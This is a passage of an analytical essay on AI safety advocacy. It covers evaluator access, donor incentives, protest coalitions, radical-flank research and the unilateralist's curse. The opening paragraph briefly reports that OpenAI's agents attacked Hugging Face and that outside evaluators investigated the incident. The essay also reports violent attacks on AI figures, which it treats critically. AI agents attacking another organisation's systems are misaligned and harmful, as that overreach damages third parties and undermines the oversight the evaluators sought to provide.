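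An evaluator can still hold back in ways that redactions don't show. METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits, because they noticed gaps in the data. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. They praised the access OpenAI gave them and stood by their findings. But they also said that they had edited the report's emphasis and tone after OpenAI's comments, and that they had written it partly with the fear that it might discourage companies from inviting evaluators after future accidents.

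Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". CeSIA's critic had the same worry about advisers who depend on a minister's goodwill. METR and Redwood at least told their readers about the pressure, whereas a minister's private adviser has no occasion to do so. The right to describe limits on their access also gives evaluators some leverage during the evaluation, because a company that withholds transcripts can expect them to mention it in the published report.

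## Moderate and confrontational groups in one movement

Protesters can press a company or a minister much harder than private advisers and evaluators, who have to consider whether they will be invited back. Outsiders often treat these groups as one movement, so one group's conduct can help or damage the others. The groups also depend on many of the same donors.

### Waiting for someone else to pay

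A law that made AI safer would benefit every donor who worries about AI, whoever paid for the campaign behind it. Suppose two foundations each value a campaign at $3 million, and it costs $2 million. Either would gain $1 million by paying for it alone. But a foundation that waits gains $3 million if the other pays, so it can expect to gain more by waiting if it thinks the chance of that is above one in three. If both wait, the campaign goes unfunded, even though either would have paid for it had it been the only possible donor. Donors have a further reason not to fund protests, because critics may blame them for what the protesters do.

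The Center for AI Policy, a Washington group that urged Congress to pass AI safety laws and has since closed, wanted donors to move money from research to advocacy. In 2025 its director estimated that US AI governance had three researchers for every advocate, and thought the ratio should be reversed. Companies profit from releasing models early and pay for little of the harm they cause. The director argued that people already understand this incentive, so more research will not change it, but a law could. In the director's view, almost any rule that made a developer consult an insurer, auditor or regulator before deploying a billion-dollar model would be better than none.

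The director also responded to three reasons for waiting: nobody yet knows which policies would help, the movement has not learned how to advocate, and it has too few experienced politicians. To the first, the director replied that a second opinion could do little harm. The director called the other two partly circular, because a movement gets experience by campaigning and gets politicians by hiring them.

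One reader replied that companies already spend money on making AI do what people intend, because unsafe products are hard to sell. If researchers found a cheap solution, the reader argued, companies would adopt it without anyone having to out-lobby an industry worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The reader added that few people are good at both research and advocacy, so moving money between them would not shift much talent. The director did not object to technical research and was comparing advocacy only with governance research. The difference in skills can also favour advocacy, since a protest group can recruit people who would never have become researchers.

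Other readers argued about whether earlier advocates had made it harder for later ones to work with Republicans. Some of those advocates had worked with the Biden administration on its 2023 executive order, and one reader thought this alone had turned Republicans against AI safety. Another thought Republican opposition was weak, and pointed to the party's support for protecting AI whistleblowers. The director had not found Republican staff hostile in 2025, but thought advocates should have insisted on support from both parties.

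The industry faces an easier collective action problem because it has fewer and richer members. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz, Perplexity, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and others backed Leading the Future, a network of political committees that launched with more than $100 million, as Transformer reported. It aimed to support candidates who favoured the industry's agenda and oppose those who did not.

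PauseAI's da Rui and Fournes describe building a movement as "high-value, badly neglected". They are seeking support for their own kind of work, but new groups have reached the same view. Humans in Control, which the researcher Vael Gates founded in January 2026, hopes to make AI safeguards an issue in the 2028 US presidential election. Its paid staff train volunteers, who recruit and lead their own teams. It says it is too early to know whether those teams will last without close supervision.

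Some of the groups' money comes from inside the AI industry. Humans in Control accepts donations from employees of frontier AI companies, but not from founders or top executives. Pull the Plug's organisers say they have an anonymous funder who works in the industry, according to a news report republished by Formosa Deportiva. Anonymity protects such a donor at work, but it also keeps outsiders from judging what the donor wants.

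### Elmore's case for outside pressure

Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, argued in 2023 that the AI safety movement was using only half of its options, because nearly everyone worked within companies and governments and hardly anyone pressed them from outside. The public seemed ready to help. In one American poll that August, 82% of adults wanted AI development to go slowly and deliberately.

Elmore's main example was animal welfare. The Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to meat, praised the meat producer Tyson Foods for investing in a start-up while The Humane League was running a social media campaign against Tyson. More radical activists were breaking into farms at night to film the animals. Elmore thought this range of groups made companies more willing to deal with the polite ones.

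The earlier cost model supports the argument. In it, a company gives way in private if it sees more than a one-in-six chance that refusing will lead to a public campaign. A different group can run that campaign, so a moderate group advising the company can benefit from the threat without making it.

Like any threat, the protesters' pressure works only if they stop when the company gives way. The adviser could ask them to hold back, but if the company found out, it might treat the adviser as one of them. Protesters can avoid some of this difficulty by publishing exactly what would end their campaign, so that the company and the adviser can both see the terms without a secret deal.

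Elmore gave evaluators as one example of insiders who would benefit. With enough public pressure, AI companies might beg evaluators to inspect their models, and evaluators would no longer have to worry about losing access. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI publicly offered outside evaluators much wider access. The Hugging Face incident explains that change better than protests do, and both companies then bargained hard over what the evaluators could publish. Still, both wanted outside approval more than they had in 2023.

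Elmore also worried that people in the movement who depend on AI companies for salaries or access may come to accept the companies' view of the problem. Another worry was that they confuse the public, because most people find it odd to help build a dangerous technology to protect others from it. The slogan "Pause AI" is short and hard to misread. It also puts the burden on companies to prove that their systems are safe, rather than on everyone else to prove that they aren't.

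Critics of this approach fear that a popular movement would be hard to steer. The researcher Anton Leicht expected "reductive overtones" to take over, and warned that association with "perceived crackpot protesters" would hurt respectable organisations. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works in AI, told Transformer that passionate people with a poor understanding of AI would overwhelm an alliance with broader anti-AI groups. Nguyen gave the example of the argument over how much water data centres use.

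Elmore conceded that the biggest danger was partisanship. If Donald Trump adopted "Pause AI" as a slogan, Elmore wrote, his opponents would turn against the idea overnight. But Elmore argued that AI would become a partisan issue anyway, and that a broad coalition would be harder to identify with one party. Such a coalition would also include many of the people whom Leicht and Nguyen wanted to keep out.

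### The London coalition

On February 28, 2026, PauseAI UK and Pull the Plug marched together past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google. Pull the Plug's founders are Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, and Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion. Transformer estimated a peak crowd of about 300, while Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day, including a public discussion afterwards.

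Maxime Fournes, who leads PauseAI's international organisation, told the crowd, "We have different concerns: safety, ethics, labor, democracy, art, human dignity," but said they had all concluded that AI should slow down. Some people had come because of data centres, others feared extinction, and a group of picture-book authors were angry that AI companies had copied their work. At Meta's office the crowd chanted about jobs, data and children, and another speaker talked mainly about the power of technology companies and hardly mentioned AI.

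Each organiser's demand competed with many others. PauseAI (2026) announced that the marchers wanted AI companies' chief executives to publicly support a pause. Pull the Plug wanted citizens' assemblies with legal force. A politician watching the march might have agreed to restrict data centres and thought that this met both demands.

One attendee disliked the result. *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* describes the atmosphere as "a sort of generic lefty anti-big-tech thing" that overshadowed the few references to human extinction. The attendee liked Fournes's speech and guessed that Pull the Plug had found most of the other speakers. This is close to what Leicht predicted. But a march for people who already worried about extinction would probably have been much smaller, as PauseAI's own protest was the previous summer.

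Later marches weaken the claim that more partners bring more people. PauseAI UK's march on November 21 drew roughly 1,000 people by one count and hundreds by another. Two weeks later, Pull the Plug and more than 30 partners, including Amnesty International UK, Extinction Rebellion and Black Lives Matter UK, held a "March Against the Machines" that began outside the BBC. LaPresse's *Londra, protesta contro l'IA* (2026) also put that crowd in the hundreds. Partners may give a campaign credibility and contacts but send few of their own members.

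The coalition's demands had also changed: according to ETV Bharat, the December marchers wanted tighter regulation and a pause in building data centres, not a pause in developing more powerful models. Campaigners worried about superintelligence might welcome both demands, since training needs data centres, but a company could build its next model in another country. A shared concern might unite the two camps better. Transformer reported that Social Change Lab, a nonprofit that studies protest movements, found autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat.

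### Do radicals help moderates?

People who defend confrontational groups often appeal to the radical flank effect, in which a lobbyist may look reasonable next to somebody blocking a road. But the public may also lump the two together and reject both.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) describes two online experiments with Americans. Each participant read about one group and then about a second, moderate group, whose description never changed. The researchers separately varied whether the first group's aims and tactics were moderate or radical. In the first experiment, with 1,116 people, the animal rights group's radical tactics included blocking traffic and throwing animal blood on meat trucks. In the second, with 1,656 people, climate activists using radical tactics damaged property and threw stones at the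 cars of fossil fuel workers.

| Outcome | First group used moderate tactics | First group used radical tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Support for the moderate animal group (7-point scale) | 5.01 | 5.25 |
| Support for the first animal group (7-point scale) | 3.94 | 2.99 |
| Support for the moderate climate group (100-point scale) | 69.3 | 73.2 |
| Willingness to act for the moderate climate group (100-point scale) | 48.9 | 53.1 |

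Support for the moderate groups rose in both experiments, but only by about a seventh of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much people's answers vary. If one person were picked at random from each condition, the one who had read about radical tactics would support the moderate group more strongly about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. In the animal experiment, the group that used radical tactics lost about four times as much support because of them as the moderate group gained.

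Radical aims, unlike radical tactics, did little to increase support for the moderate group in either experiment, although they made people identify with it more in the first. PauseAI has a far-reaching demand but forbids lawbreaking, so this evidence suggests it would do less for moderate groups than an organisation that breaks windows. The results are also some evidence against Elmore's expectation that the demand for a pause would make milder rules look moderate, but the experiments measured support for groups, and Elmore was talking mainly about support for policies.

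Simpson and colleagues point out that their design favoured a positive result. Participants read about the two groups one after the other, which made the contrast obvious, and no hostile politician or newspaper told them the groups were the same. The researchers found no sign that radical tactics reduced support for the wider cause, and their results did not depend on which party a participant supported.

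Social Change Lab looked for the effect outside the laboratory. In November 2022 the British climate group Just Stop Oil spent a week blocking the M25, the motorway around London. The polling company YouGov surveyed 1,741 people just before the protests and reached 1,415 of them again afterwards. The share who supported the goals of Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.4% to 53.7%. The more people's awareness of Just Stop Oil had grown, the more their view of Friends of the Earth tended to improve.

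Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues later published the results in a journal as *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (2024). The Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026) presents the rise in support, which it equates to two million more supporters, as evidence for the radical flank effect. The fund gives money to disruptive protesters, so it has an interest in that interpretation.

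Much of the rise in support may have had another cause, such as the UN climate conference COP27, which took place at the same time. The survey had no comparison group of people who missed the protests. Average awareness of Just Stop Oil rose by 0.21 points, and each additional point of awareness was associated with 0.09 points more support for Friends of the Earth. Multiplying the two gives a rise in support of about 0.02 points, a third of the average rise of 0.06. The protests may have affected support in ways that awareness doesn't measure, but this calculation is a reason to treat the two million figure with caution.

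Greater awareness of Just Stop Oil was not associated with greater support for climate policies. The association was slightly negative, though this could have been due to chance. There was weak evidence that people already sympathetic to the cause became more sympathetic and sceptics became less so. For AI campaigners who want a law, the effect on policy support matters more than whether a moderate charity becomes popular.

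Other experiments conflict on whether extreme tactics harm the wider movement. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* found that extreme actions reduced willingness to join the movement and support for policies such as a carbon tax, and that more extreme actions did more damage. It found no benefit for a moderate group. Two studies, of 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain, found that extreme tactics turned people against the activists but not against the wider movement (Anthropocene Magazine, *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests*, 2025). The only result these experiments share with those of Simpson and colleagues is that extreme tactics reduced support for the activists who used them.

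Applying these findings to AI campaigns takes some guesswork. Social Change Lab suggests that the effect may work best in large movements, where the public can easily tell the factions apart. By the end of the M25 protests, 92% of the people surveyed said they had heard of Just Stop Oil, and Friends of the Earth had been well known for decades. Few people could explain the difference between PauseAI, Stop AI, Stop the AI Race and Pull the Plug, and a moderate group gains nothing from the contrast if people confuse it with a confrontational one.

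Rogers, one of the researchers on the Just Stop Oil study, also gave Transformer a more encouraging example. Insulate Britain blocked major roads to demand better-insulated homes. The public disliked the campaign, but it made home insulation a far more prominent issue, and more moderate groups then won policy changes. Rogers warned that violence could instead bring down a whole movement.

### Direct action and threats of violence

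According to Morgan's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026), Stop AI's founders, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, met through PauseAI. Reichstadter had already used the kind of tactic PauseAI forbids when he spent 28 hours on top of a Washington bridge to protest against the Supreme Court's abortion ruling. PauseAI could keep its members within the law, but those who left set up an organisation without its ban on illegal protest.

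In late 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat allegedly made by a senior member of Stop AI. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence. A prompt condemnation may help a moderate group as well as limit the damage. Simpson and colleagues thought that a moderate group might gain more from the contrast with radicals if it publicly distanced itself from them, and that opponents could reverse the effect by linking the two.

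More serious incidents followed in 2026, according to the report in Formosa Deportiva. In April a protester threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house, and somebody angry about plans for data centres fired shots into the home of an Indianapolis politician. In September vandals smashed windows at Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. Mauro Lubrano, who studies political violence at Leiden University, expected more people to turn to violence if governments kept ignoring demands for accountability.

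Most direct action has been far milder. In August, Wynd Kaufmyn went to jail for blocking the entrance to OpenAI's headquarters, and is believed to be the first anti-AI protester jailed for direct action. That autumn, four Pull the Plug activists interrupted an industry dinner in London where an Nvidia executive was speaking. One filmed while the others unfurled a banner, and staff wrestled them out. Another member climbed on a chair at an AI conference and gave a speech that got 153,000 likes on Instagram, which let a group of about 300 members reach many people with little effort.

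Fournes calls direct action "extremely counterproductive" and predicts that it would provoke "an immune response" from society and let AI companies portray campaigners as criminals. Research on protest supports him about damage to the activists who take part, but is divided about everyone else. Most of it also tested tactics much harsher than a banner at a dinner, and people who dislike stone-throwing may not mind a protest that embarrasses a technology executive.

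PauseAI's recruitment seems to have depended more on news than on tactics. About 50 people a week volunteered before the Hugging Face incident, and about 100 a week afterwards. In the week of Jacob Coxon's warning that superintelligence could kill everyone, 681 signed up. PauseAI held protests in Paris, London and Berlin that week, which must have helped, but a resignation from Anthropic had given people a reason to look for a group, and PauseAI already existed for them to join.

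The argument over lawbreaking was still going on at the end of the year. Pho (2026) reported in *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* that police arrested demonstrators at Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters on November 19, the day the company's shares began trading. December 2 was the tenth day of Elliot Callender's hunger strike there. In *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, Pho (2026) described a gap between how urgent the danger is, according to AI safety advocates, and how willing they are to take drastic measures.

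Campaigners who believe that AI could kill everyone can seem insincere if they only write letters. *The case for civil disobedience for the AI movement* argues that powerful industries tend to dismiss first researchers' warnings and then demonstrations, so campaigners escalate to sit-ins and blockades. But high stakes do not show that a blockade works. If a blockade turned the public against regulation, someone who expects extinction would have more to lose than someone who expects a few lost jobs. Advocates who expect the worst outcomes therefore have the most reason to ask for evidence before they escalate.

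### When one group can act for everyone

The groups do not need each other's permission, so if nine decide that a stunt would hurt the cause and the tenth disagrees, the stunt goes ahead. The decision falls to the group that is most optimistic about the stunt, and when the stunt is a bad idea, that group is usually wrong. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that this produces too many bad initiatives even when everyone means well.

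Their model assumes that an action has a true but unknown value for the common good. Each group makes its own estimate, with a random error that is equally likely to be positive or negative, and acts if the estimate is above zero. Suppose a blockade's true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each group then has about a 16% chance of judging the blockade worthwhile. If *p* is that chance and *N* is the number of groups, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>.

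| Groups able to act | Chance that at least one goes ahead |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 30 | 99% |

Accidents therefore become more likely as the movement grows, even if no group in it becomes more reckless. The same arithmetic applies to individuals. If one supporter in 10,000 would wrongly decide that violence helps, a movement of 1,000 people has about a 10% chance of including such a person, and a movement of 100,000 almost certainly includes at least one.

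Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies, including sharing what the groups know, though they may still disagree afterwards, and taking a vote and accepting the result. With five groups and the same errors, at least one would go ahead with the harmful blockade 58% of the time if each decided alone, but a majority would approve it only about 3% of the time.

A group that cannot consult the others can require a higher estimate before it acts. It should imagine that no other group is in favour, because its decision matters only in that case, and ask whether it would still trust its estimate. If harmful and helpful actions are equally common and most are minor, the best rule for four groups is to act only when the estimate exceeds 1. This reduces the chance of the harmful blockade from 50% to 9%. An action whose true value is +1 would still go ahead 94% of the time, because only one of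 the four estimates has to exceed 1.

Several of the model's assumptions do not hold for real campaigners. They read the same news and talk to the same people, so their errors are not independent. A lone mistake is therefore less likely than in the table, but voting also corrects fewer errors. Campaigners also have different aims. A blockade that turned politicians against a pause could look like a success to someone who mainly wanted to stop a data centre. Finally, a vote binds only those who accept it, and Stop AI's founders would not accept PauseAI's rule.

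Bostrom and colleagues also describe the reverse problem, in which any one member can block a good initiative. If all 30 partners in a march had to approve a joint statement, and each had a 16% chance of wrongly rejecting a good one, a good statement would almost never be approved. Coalitions can avoid this by choosing wording too vague to offend anyone, or by letting each partner publish its own demands. A majority vote would be better for a movement that wants one clear demand, but the outvoted partners might leave.

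Conformity can also silence people who are right. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret records of the Vietnam War. Most colleagues with access to the papers would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successful dissenters and forget the rest, and that the vote could include outsiders whom the decision would affect. Coxon's public resignation raises the same problem. A vote among worried colleagues at Anthropic might well have favoured staying and arguing in private, and in that case PauseAI would have had far fewer volunteers that week.
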